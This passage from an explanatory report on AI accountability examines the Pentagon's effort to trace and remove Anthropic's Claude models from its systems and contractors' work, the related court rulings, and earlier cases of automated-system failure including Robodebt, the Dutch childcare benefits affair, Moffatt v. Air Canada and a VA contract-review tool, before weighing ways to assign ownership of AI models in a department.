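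That result is encouraging for the links they recorded, but it doesn't show how many they missed. Private contracts leave no public document, and a tool's most important supplier may be named in one of them. The federal inventory helps even less. Its form has no field for a model's name or version, so an investigator would usually have to stop at the second link.

A department can estimate how many uses of a shared model its dependency graph misses by comparing the graph with a second source, such as network logs or the provider's bills. Suppose the logs reveal 20 uses and the graph contains 15 of them. The graph is then probably about 75% complete, and if it lists 30 uses in total, the true number is around 40. This works only if the two sources miss different uses. An agent that runs on a former employee's personal account could be missing from both, which would make the estimate too low.

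## What did the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's models show?

In 2026 the Department of Defense had to find everyone who used Anthropic's Claude models, after banning the company from its own systems and from its contractors' work for the department. It had to start from the provider's name and trace the users, the same reverse search for which the benefits department needed a dependency graph. The search had to cover the military services, their contractors and those contractors' suppliers, which made it an unusually large test of whether an organisation can find a model it has decided to remove.

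### The dispute and the two court cases

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon included bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two bans.

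Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations, and feared that a model might stop working during one. It also said the uses that worried Anthropic were already prohibited, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

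After talks failed in February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She struck down the designation under the first law, which covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her final order left the department free to drop Claude and choose another provider.

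On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a broader 2018 law. Reuters reported that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not restrictions a contractor had stated openly. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, so the designation remained in force. Morse predicted that day that the court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

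Both courts considered who could change Claude's behaviour. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter a deployed model, shut it down or see the department's prompts. The appeals majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version by training it, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Both points can be true, but Lin's matters more for the search, because a company that can't see how a customer uses its model can't list those uses. Anthropic could at most have named the contractors and platforms it supplied directly.

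### How the order travelled

Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* followed the order from Hegseth to the contractors of one laboratory.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announced the ban on X | Six months, or 27 August |
| 6 March | The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered removal from all the department's systems | 180 days, or 2 September |
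| 2 April | Davies issued a nearly identical memo | 180 days, or 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issued its own order | Followed Davies's directive |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors | Report any use by 1 August and remove it by 1 September |

The March memo also required companies to stop using Anthropic's products on defence contracts. CBS News reported that only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for mission-critical work that had no viable alternative and came with a plan to limit the risk.

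The new memo, dated 2 April, no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Lin had temporarily blocked one of the designations a week earlier, and the case went to appeal on the same day as the memo, according to a court brief by the trade group TechNet and others (2026). Perhaps the department wanted an order that didn't depend on the disputed label, but that is a guess, and the department did not answer Breaking Defense's request for comment.

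The Air Force took 49 days after the second memo to issue an order less than a page long. When the laboratory sent its July notice, 98 of the 180 days had passed. The laboratory had contacted some contractors earlier, but those who first heard about the requirement from that notice had 23 days to find and report every use.

In March, the laboratory asked its contractors to search their own systems and report what they found, rather than writing only to the companies whose contracts involved Claude. This suggests that it had no list of those contracts, or didn't trust the one it had.

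Civilian agencies reacted much faster. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared chat platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered a firewall block. None of these steps required an inventory, because an administrator can block a website without knowing who visits it or why.

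Finding Claude inside other products was harder for civilian agencies too. Three days after Trump's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The department had the government's longest AI inventory, but it still had to ask employees what relied on Claude.

### What contractors had to sign

In July the law firm Mayer Brown described the requests reaching contractors as a "confusing patchwork". Its *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) reports that agencies, and even offices within the same agency, sent forms with different deadlines, scopes and wording. Some forms had companies tick "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products, and at least one was so badly drafted that a company could arguably tick either. Others were long questionnaires that also covered suppliers and future plans.

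A prime contractor, which deals directly with the government, would receive one form and write its own version for its suppliers. Some of these versions asked the supplier either to certify that it had audited all its systems and vendors and found none of Anthropic's models, or to attach a plan for full removal by a fixed date. A small company that supplied several primes could receive several different forms in one week.

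The military contractor General Atomics (2026) sent its suppliers a much vaguer notice in April. It told them the department required removal within 180 days, but didn't say when the 180 days began. The notice was probably based on the March version of Davies's memo, because it described Anthropic's products as an unacceptable supply chain risk, a phrase the second memo had dropped. A supplier could reasonably have calculated a deadline of 2 September, but by then the department was working to 29 September.

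Differences in wording also affect what the department can learn from the answers. Suppose a company sells the Air Force software that predicts which spare parts a base will need. The company's marketing staff use Claude to write brochures for civilian customers. The software also includes another vendor's search box, which runs on Claude, but the company doesn't know that.

| Question on the form | The company's honest answer | What the department learns |
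|---|---|---|
| Do you use Anthropic's products to perform this contract? | No, as far as we know | Nothing about the search box |
| Do you use Anthropic's products anywhere in the company? | Yes | A use unrelated to defence work |
| Do any of your suppliers use them in what you sell us? | We need to ask | The search box, if the vendor replies |

If one office asked the first question and another asked the second, the total of their "yes" answers would be meaningless. The first office would miss a use that mattered, and the second would count a use that the department had no power to ban. Hegseth barred contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, but the government later acknowledged in court that the designation didn't cover contractors' work for other customers.

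Mayer Brown noted that many questionnaires cited the federal law against false statements, and advised companies not to certify more than they had verified. This is sensible advice, but a company that has checked only one contract will then certify only that one, so the department gets statements that are more accurate but cover less.

### Why a supplier may not know

Software companies often buy parts of their products from each other, and Breaking Defense pointed out that the final user may not know an application relies on Anthropic. In the spare-parts example, the company's contract might list the search vendor but not the model the vendor uses. The vendor might in turn rent its AI from a cloud service that offers many models. Each company would know its own supplier, but there might be no one who knows the whole chain.

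Like Bureau C's vendor, the search vendor could also switch models unannounced, so an honest "no" in July could be wrong by September.

The California court's order also mentions that some contractors supplied products made with the help of Anthropic's technology. If an engineer used Claude to write part of a program, the finished program may contain no model and never contact Anthropic. A scan of network traffic would find nothing, and removing Claude from the engineer's computer would leave the program unchanged. Offices could reasonably disagree about whether such a program contains anything to remove.

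Employees can also use Claude outside work systems. One US official told DefenseScoop that they paid for Claude at home and did in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official didn't say whether this included government work. If it did, neither a contractor's form nor a search of the department's networks would have revealed it.

The appeals court's majority said that Hegseth had made a clean break to avoid the delay and expense of a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. The judges were explaining why he didn't choose a narrower measure. Their explanation isn't a finding about the department's records, but it would be weak if the department had already known where contractors were using Claude. The ban didn't avoid the inquiry, because contractors had to search for Claude to remove it.

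### Was Claude still in Maven?

Claude's best-known military use was in the targeting tool Maven. Palantir, a software company, built the version called the Maven Smart System, which the US military used in the war with Iran. A source told CBS News that the military mainly used Claude to search and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. In a news summary, McNamee cited a *Washington Post* report that the military would keep using Claude in Maven until it had phased in a replacement.

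Parts of the Pentagon seem to have moved away from Anthropic's models at different times. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems.

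On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's AI office, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved off Anthropic's models. He said all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). But in October the BBC's sources said Claude had still been in Maven the week before.

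These accounts conflict, although both could be partly true. Palantir could have made another model the default while leaving Claude available to some users, most commands could have switched while one kept the old version, or Davies could have granted an exemption. Alternatively, Michael may have been wrong, or the BBC's sources may have seen an old menu option that no longer worked. Michael had an obvious interest in reporting success, while the anonymous sources' motives are harder to judge.

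Usage logs could settle the matter by showing when Maven last sent a request to Claude, and from which command. Without them, it is safer to conclude only that the public can't tell when Claude left Maven. That is still a poor result, because Maven is one of the department's most prominent AI systems and has a single main contractor, which presumably knew which models it had installed.

The 90% figure is also less informative than it looks. Michael was speaking about classified systems, so it doesn't describe the thousands of companies that received forms. Vincent doesn't report whether Michael was counting systems, users or requests. Any such percentage covers only the uses the department knows about. Suppose there were 200 uses and the department had found 150. If it moved 135 of those, it could truthfully report 90%, although it had moved only about two-thirds of the total.

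### Dependence on one model

Michael told reporters that "one of the mistakes" his own department had made was to be "solely reliant on one model". He thought this would have been a mistake even without the dispute. In March he had said that telling Hegseth about the dependence was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership", according to Fortune (2026). Until shortly before then, Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified work.

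He was right about the risk, since a department with a tested alternative could have replaced Claude sooner. His remark also suggests that senior officials hadn't appreciated how much they depended on Anthropic. They may still have known where Claude was used, because a general could know that Maven used Claude without realising that nothing else was ready to replace it.

Using several models will make it harder to find where one is used the next time officials have to search. When Claude was the only model authorised on classified systems, an official could guess that a language feature there ran on Claude. Maven's users now have models from OpenAI and xAI, so that guess would no longer work.

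### Why the removal took so long

Not knowing where Claude was is only one possible reason for the delay. The lawsuits gave offices a reason to wait, since a court could have made them reverse expensive changes. But at least one designation remained in force throughout, so the lawsuits never removed the department's legal basis for telling contractors to act. The administration also sent mixed signals. Around April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. In September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration still did not fully agree about the company.

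There were technical reasons too. Scientific American reported that the department had to remove each integration separately, and that any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified system. One person it interviewed called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office could take months. By that standard, moving most classified work in about six months would be fairly quick.

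Operational need is the most convincing explanation for keeping Claude in Maven. The military was using Maven in a war, and the reported plan was to keep Claude until a replacement was ready. Officials could hardly have made that plan without knowing that Maven used Claude.

Among contractors, ignorance probably played a much larger part. The department had to ask them what they used, and many of them had to ask their own suppliers. The lawsuits and security approvals don't explain why it needed to ask. The inconsistent forms also suggest that no office had decided in advance what such a search should cover. It is less clear how many uses the search missed, because the department has not published a total or the results of an independent check.

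### Finding a model and answering for it

Even with a perfect search, the department would have learned only where Claude was. Suppose an intelligence summary in Maven leaves out a report that civilians have moved into a building, and an officer approves a strike on it. Records that identify the model as Claude would help investigators reproduce the mistake, but the investigators would still need to find out who had decided that Claude's summaries were good enough for targeting, who had checked them since, and whether the officer could have read the original reports.

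Anthropic could explain some things about the model, but it couldn't see the prompt or the summary. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud providers and the department tested each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests. Most of the explanation would therefore have to come from the department or Palantir. It may be unclear which office should give it while the CDAO's revised charter and the assessment framework ordered by Congress are pending.

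Replacing Claude raises the same questions about the new models. Scientific American noted that every AI model fails in its own ways. An analyst who has learned to double-check dates in Claude's summaries may not know what to check in ChatGPT's. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He did not compare how often the three models leave out something important, and an officer approving a strike would need that information more than users' preferences.

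## Who has been held to answer when an automated system went wrong?

A fatal mistake in Maven would raise questions such as who approved the system and who knew about its faults. Those questions have already come up over a welfare debt scheme in Australia, childcare benefit checks in the Netherlands, an airline's chatbot in Canada and a contract-review tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

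These cases aren't a representative sample. They came to light because there were many victims, a customer refused to give up, or journalists obtained the code. They give some indication of who answers once somebody investigates, but not of how often investigations happen.

### Robodebt was a simple calculation

Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). Many of them didn't owe the money.

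The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt described it as "a system of business rules" that would stay the same until a person changed them, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Robodebt did not use a learned model. The Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be a whole year. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

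Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her employer reports only her total for the year, A$13,000. The system divides that by the year's 26 fortnights and treats her as having earned A$500 in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$300 (a simplified rule), she appears to have been overpaid by A$100 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. The department could then demand A$1,300 plus a 10% penalty, even though she owed nothing.

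Robodebt shows how much trouble divided responsibility can cause even without the difficulties that AI adds. Nobody had to worry about drift or about a supplier replacing the model, and checking a result took only division.

Robodebt was also a kind of repurposing. Officials had used averaging for years, but rarely, and usually with the person's agreement and some other evidence. They had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. Robodebt made averaging the default and applied it to a pool of 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

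### Two departments, each with half the problem

Staff in Human Services came up with the scheme, but a separate department, Social Services, was responsible for policy and had the expertise in welfare law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, agreed in February 2015 that officials should develop the scheme. Cabinet then approved it for that year's budget.

Both departments had been warned in 2014, according to a Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet summary of the Royal Commission's report. Human Services found that just over 95% of the debts it calculated by averaging differed from the amounts its staff worked out by hand. Lawyers at Social Services advised that such debts might not be consistent with the law.

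According to LSJ, the Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed on its legal advice at the time. Social Services did object in January 2015, but a Human Services official then removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from the description of the scheme in a draft brief for ministers. The proposal that went to Cabinet falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Goulburn Post reported that the Royal Commission described a "chasm" between the two departments and confusion between agencies about their responsibilities.

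The division of work made it easier to hide the problem, but some officials understood both the calculation and the legal objection and still let the scheme proceed.

Several outside checks failed in 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked Social Services for its legal advice. The department at first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a false explanation. Its head also assured the Ombudsman in writing that the scheme was lawful, without checking whether it was. The Ombudsman relied on this assurance in a published report, which both departments then cited to defend the scheme.

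A tribunal member decided in March 2017 that averaging was not enough evidence of one person's debt. Human Services did not appeal, but it continued to use averaging on everybody else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the departments tell senior officials about significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

### What happened to the officials

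Three bodies have judged individuals' conduct, including the Royal Commission, which made findings in 2023 and referred people to other bodies for possible punishment. The Australian Public Service Commission reported in September 2024 that 12 of the 16 people referred to it had broken the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in all.

Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services until September 2017, accounted for 12 of the breaches. Among other things, she failed to ensure anyone sought legal advice about the scheme in 2017, and caused averaging to resume that August when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be wrong. The inquiry did not substantiate an allegation that she misled Cabinet. Campbell said she was being made a "scapegoat", according to Information Age's *Failure of government*. Her successor, Renée Leon, accounted for 13 breaches, including misrepresenting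 the department's legal position to the Ombudsman in 2019.

Neither woman faced a sanction, because both had left the service. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commission could investigate former agency heads. If the two women seek public service work in the following five years, they must disclose the findings when asked. The commission recommended sanctions ranging from reprimands and fines to demotions for the four people still in the service, but one of them retired before the sanction could take effect.

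The third body, the National Anti-Corruption Commission, investigated six people for corruption. In March 2026, *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that the commission had found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison. According to Canberra Daily, it blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading.

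Nobody will be prosecuted as a result. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that the key admissions are inadmissible in criminal proceedings, and that the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Investigators who can compel people to talk may learn much more about what happened, but prosecutors may be unable to use those answers.

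The government paid far more than any official did. Robodebt victims received about A$112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* put the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, more than three times what the scheme had recovered.

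### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, mostly during the 2010s, and often demanded that they repay everything they had received. Unlike Robodebt, this affair involved a learned model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the authority used it to score applications for risk, and foreign nationality could raise the score. An official then reviewed the high-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored high.

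The model caused only part of the damage. It helped decide which families officials investigated, but the debts came from a harsh reading of the law, under which a small error or a missing payment could cost a family its whole benefit.

As in Australia, an insider had given a warning. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

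A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials in 2020 and called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". It blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker prime minister and led the next government. Prosecutors decided not to bring a criminal case against the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but the money stayed within the state.

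A cabinet's resignation is one of the most severe political penalties in a democracy. But because the cabinet resigned collectively, nobody had to establish who had approved nationality as a risk factor.

### An airline disowns its chatbot

Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022, after his grandmother died. It suggested that he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's staff later told him that the airline didn't allow this, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims in British Columbia.

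Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave him misleading information, and that Moffatt lost money by relying on it. The law firm Lerners explains that these are the elements of negligent misrepresentation.

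Moffatt won about C$650 plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to blame the computer, which is one of Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability. The airline didn't explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need to know. The case was about whether Air Canada owed a customer money, so the tribunal didn't establish who wrote the chatbot's answers, whether a vendor was involved, who in the airline should have checked them, or whether anyone answered to the airline for the mistake.

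### A temporary team's tool at Veterans Affairs

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a temporary team that President Trump set up to cut spending, placed a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). He wrote a program that used a general-purpose language model to identify contracts the VA could cancel, which it labelled "munchable". In June, ProPublica obtained the code and reported that the program had flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

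The program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, so the model could miss what a long contract was for. The output also wrongly listed about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth only around $35,000.

Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend running his code and simply acting on its output. The VA said its own staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. ProPublica found about two dozen flagged contracts that the department had since cancelled, but staff may have cancelled them for reasons unrelated to the tool.

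If both accounts are right, the reviewers were responsible for catching the tool's mistakes. That is reasonable only if they knew about its faults and had time to read each contract. Lavingia left after less than two months, soon after speaking to a journalist about his work, so the department, like Bureau E, had lost the person who best understood its system. Two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

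### Who answered?

| | Robodebt | Dutch benefits | Air Canada | VA contract tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it? | Human Services | The tax authority | Not in the decision | A DOGE engineer |
| Who approved or used it? | A minister and Cabinet approved it; Human Services used it | The tax authority used it | Air Canada | VA staff reviewed its results |
| Who knew of a fault? | Officials in both departments | A staff lawyer warned of unlawful treatment | Unknown | The engineer accepted that it made mistakes |
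| Who demanded an explanation? | Tribunal, Ombudsman, Royal Commission and others | Parliament and a regulator | A customer, through a tribunal | Journalists and two senators |
| What did it cost the organisation? | More than A$2.4 billion | Compensation and fines | About C$650 plus interest and fees | Bad publicity |
| What happened to individuals? | Sanctions for serving staff; corruption findings against two people | The cabinet resigned | Nobody identified | The engineer left, apparently for other reasons |

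None of the four cases clearly involved one office approving a model and another then changing or repurposing it. The IRS's audit-selection model comes closer, because two other units adopted it, but GAO's complaint was not about harm to a taxpayer.

The organisation usually had to answer to outsiders before any individual had to answer within it. In the Air Canada case, the process ended once the company had answered to outsiders. Only Robodebt led to a detailed public account of what particular officials had done. That account took a Royal Commission with 115 witnesses and more than 958,000 documents, an effort few departments would make over a small error such as a misrouted letter.

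### Did the nearest human take the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the blame may fall on a human operator who had little control over it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator absorbs blame that would otherwise reach the technology and the company behind it.

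A 2018 crash in Arizona fits her argument fairly well. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly responsible, but federal investigators had also criticised Uber's safety practices.

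Robodebt fits much less well. The inquiries into current and former public servants covered executives and senior executives, not the staff who answered the telephones. The Australian Public Service Commission contrasted the failures at senior levels with front-line and junior officers who had properly raised concerns and were not heard. Its *Insight 2* describes very senior leaders blaming their peers, their own leaders and their junior staff. The commission rejected this, saying that leaders who delegate a function remain accountable for it.

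It also concluded that no single person was accountable for the whole scheme, and that several people's failings had together kept it going. This is close to Thompson's approach of judging each official by their own actions. It shows that individual findings are possible even when many people were involved, provided somebody has the time and legal powers to examine each person's part.

But the punishments did not match the seriousness of the findings. The Australian Public Service Commission could punish only people who still worked for the government, so a serving manager could be demoted a grade while a former head of department with a dozen breaches received no penalty. The Commission's *Executive summary* notes that the Royal Commission had referred only serving employees to it for this reason. Ministers and agency heads later referred the former officials.

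Elish's idea fits the period before any investigation better, if it includes people outside the organisation. Robodebt had removed most of the staff who used to check each case, so the nearest human was often the person who received the debt. That person had to disprove a calculation about income from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months. Dutch officials also blamed parents for years before anyone seriously blamed the officials. In both countries, those at the top were blamed only after a long and expensive inquiry, which most failures never get.

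At the VA, the reviewers are the most likely to end up in the crumple zone. The engineer has said nobody should follow his tool without checking, and the department has said its staff did check. If the VA cancelled an important contract by mistake, both statements would suggest that whoever signed the review was responsible.

### Do courts always reach the organisation?

Another common view is that a court will hold the organisation that used a system responsible, however it divided the work internally. Moffatt's case supports this, and so, eventually, does Robodebt. The two departments in Robodebt belonged to the same government, so victims could sue it without proving which department had caused their loss. Cooper and colleagues point out that a party may have to answer because it has the money to pay or because of its place in a hierarchy, even if it didn't directly cause the harm. This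 helps victims. A claimant whose payments were stopped by Bureau B's fraud tool could sue the department without learning that the model came from Bureau A.

The Dutch affair is a serious counterexample. Parents went to court, but for years the country's highest administrative court upheld the rule that they must repay everything. It changed its position only in October 2019, and later admitted it had kept the harsh rule for too long. The courts knew which organisation was responsible, but they thought it was acting lawfully.

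Robodebt also shows how long it can take to hold an organisation to account in court, even when the law is against it. In November 2019, more than two and a half years after the tribunal's decision of March 2017, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Some victims who asked for an individual assessment under the latest settlement will not be paid until at least mid-2028.

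Victims must also know that something went wrong before they can go to court. Moffatt had the chatbot's answer in writing and soon found out that it was false. A parent selected by a risk model could not see the score, and a claimant whose medical report was missing from a summary might never find out. The contractors at the VA would know that they had lost their contracts, but they might have little to sue for even if the tool was wrong. The government can often end a contract for its own convenience and pay only limited costs.

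Compensation may also leave the system unchanged. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish it from stopping a harm, correcting it and preventing the next one. Robodebt's victims eventually got some of each, since the government ended the scheme, refunded or cancelled debts, paid compensation and changed some of its procedures. Moffatt received C$650, but the tribunal did not order Air Canada to correct its chatbot or put anyone in charge of it, and the award may have been too small to prompt the airline to do either.

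## Would one central owner work better than shared responsibility?

After paying Moffatt, Air Canada was free to decide whether to put anyone in charge of its chatbot. The fictional benefits department faces the same decision about its models. It could name one owner for each model, give a central office power over all of them, or leave most of them with local owners who follow common rules. It could also divide responsibility among everyone in the supply chain according to what each controls. A department can combine these arrangements, but each has a weakness.

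### A named owner for every model

If every model has a named owner, a forum knows in advance whom to call if something goes wrong. When two offices share a duty, each can assume that the other has done the checking, an excuse that a sole owner does not have.

The duty lasts longer if it belongs to a post rather than a person. If the head of Bureau E automatically owned any agent whose builder had left, she would have become responsible for the document-chasing agent on the day the employee resigned, even if nobody had noticed that it needed a new owner. A similar rule could make an office that found a new use for a model responsible for that use from the first day, whether or not it had told anyone.

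Such a rule passes on the duty without the knowledge needed to carry it out. The head of E could own an agent that she had never heard of and couldn't stop because she didn't have the password. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where someone formally responsible lacks the authority to intervene. An owner without that authority is mostly useful as a scapegoat. Only six passages in the papers and interviews they analysed dealt with this problem, so their work can't show how common it is.

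Ownership can also give people a reason not to look for faults. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that an organisation that monitors its AI closely creates evidence that it knew about a problem, while one that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. A manager who expects to be blamed for any fault she finds is similarly tempted to monitor less.

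A department can deal with both problems, but doing so takes substantial resources. The owner would need the power to switch the model off and a budget for testing it, and the model's builders would have to answer her questions. She should be able to refuse ownership in writing, in which case the department would stop using the model. Her superiors would also have to treat failing to check the model as worse than finding and reporting a fault. A department with forty important models could probably do all this. One with thousands of agents built by its staff would have to give each manager a whole group of agents to own, or let staff build fewer.

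### A central office that can stop models

A central office can compare bureaus, which the owner of a single model can't. It could see that three of them run the same faulty version and warn all three at once. It could also hire specialist testers whom no bureau could afford alone. Its staff wouldn't depend on the fraud tool to meet a savings target, so they could reject it more easily.

A central owner's power to stop a model matters more than its position on the organisation chart. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) recommends "concentrated veto authority" and direct access to technical information, because people who oversee AI often can't halt a deployment even when they have found a risk.

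A central office that had to approve every AI tool would soon have a long queue. If ten reviewers each took two days per tool, they could review about 1,100 tools a year. Reviewing the 103,000 agents that Department of Defense staff built in spring 2026 would take them over 90 years. Staff who couldn't wait might turn to public chatbots, and the office would then know less about AI use in the department than before.

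A central owner's distance from the work is harder to fix. Reviewers might confirm that Bureau B's tool flags about the right number of claimants without realising that a flag stops someone's rent money the same week. They could also delay everybody's payments by switching off Bureau C's software, if the bureau no longer has enough staff to summarise cases by hand.

The office could shorten the queue by requiring advance approval for only a few tools and monitoring many in use. The department's chat platform could register each agent automatically when somebody creates it, so reviewers could concentrate on uses that affect people's payments. Reed and colleagues want overseers to see logs and test results while a system is running, and possibly to have the authority to suspend it. They think this is practical only if software does much of the monitoring, which would give the department another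 system that needs an owner. Each bureau could help with the problem of distance by telling the office in advance what would happen if its tool stopped.

### Local owners and a team for shared models

Leaving models with the offices that use them gives responsibility to the people closest to the consequences. The head of appeals knows what a missing medical report can do to a claimant. Under common rules, she would keep the same records as other owners, and a central team would look after any model that several offices shared.

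Some large organisations already avoid relying on a central review board. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), which draws on an assessment of one large organisation, describes teams that assess their own systems, review each other's and use checks built into their software. It leaves open when such arrangements work.

Arrangements that treat local and shared models differently are most likely to fail when a model passes from one bureau to another. Bureau A's sorter was a local model until Bureau B adopted it. It then became a shared model, but neither bureau had to tell anyone. Any two bureaus could share a model privately, and the number of possible pairs rises from ten with five bureaus to 190 with twenty. A central team that hears about sharing only by chance will miss a lot of it.

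The common rules could settle this in advance. A model could count as shared as soon as a second office used it, and the second office would have to report it, since the first might not know. Bureau A would remain responsible for the model, and Bureau B for its own use of it, until the central team accepted the model in writing. The two bureaus might test some of the same things, but that is better than a gap in which nobody tests anything.

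This still relies on B to report its use, and a busy team may not bother. Sculley and colleagues suggest access restrictions for undeclared consumers. These are more dependable, because B's request to use the model would create the record.

### Dividing responsibility along the supply chain

Making named people inside the department responsible doesn't make the companies outside it responsible. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) notes that even a system built in-house often relies on a complex supply chain. An owner who has to answer for the whole system will therefore answer for some things she could neither see nor change.

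Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that accountability should follow what each party does and controls. They use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the supply chain beyond which a party can't see. A company usually knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps those one step further away. The foundation model's provider doesn't know how Bureau B uses the model, and Bureau B doesn't know how the provider trained it. A reliable risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, so perhaps nobody in the chain can do one.

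Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft EU AI Act on these grounds. Under the draft, a customer who used an AI service for a purpose its provider hadn't intended could become responsible for how the provider had trained and tested it. The provider, who could change the training, would have had no obligations. They warned that customers might just pretend to comply. The Act now addresses part of this criticism, because the original provider must usually still supply documentation and technical access.

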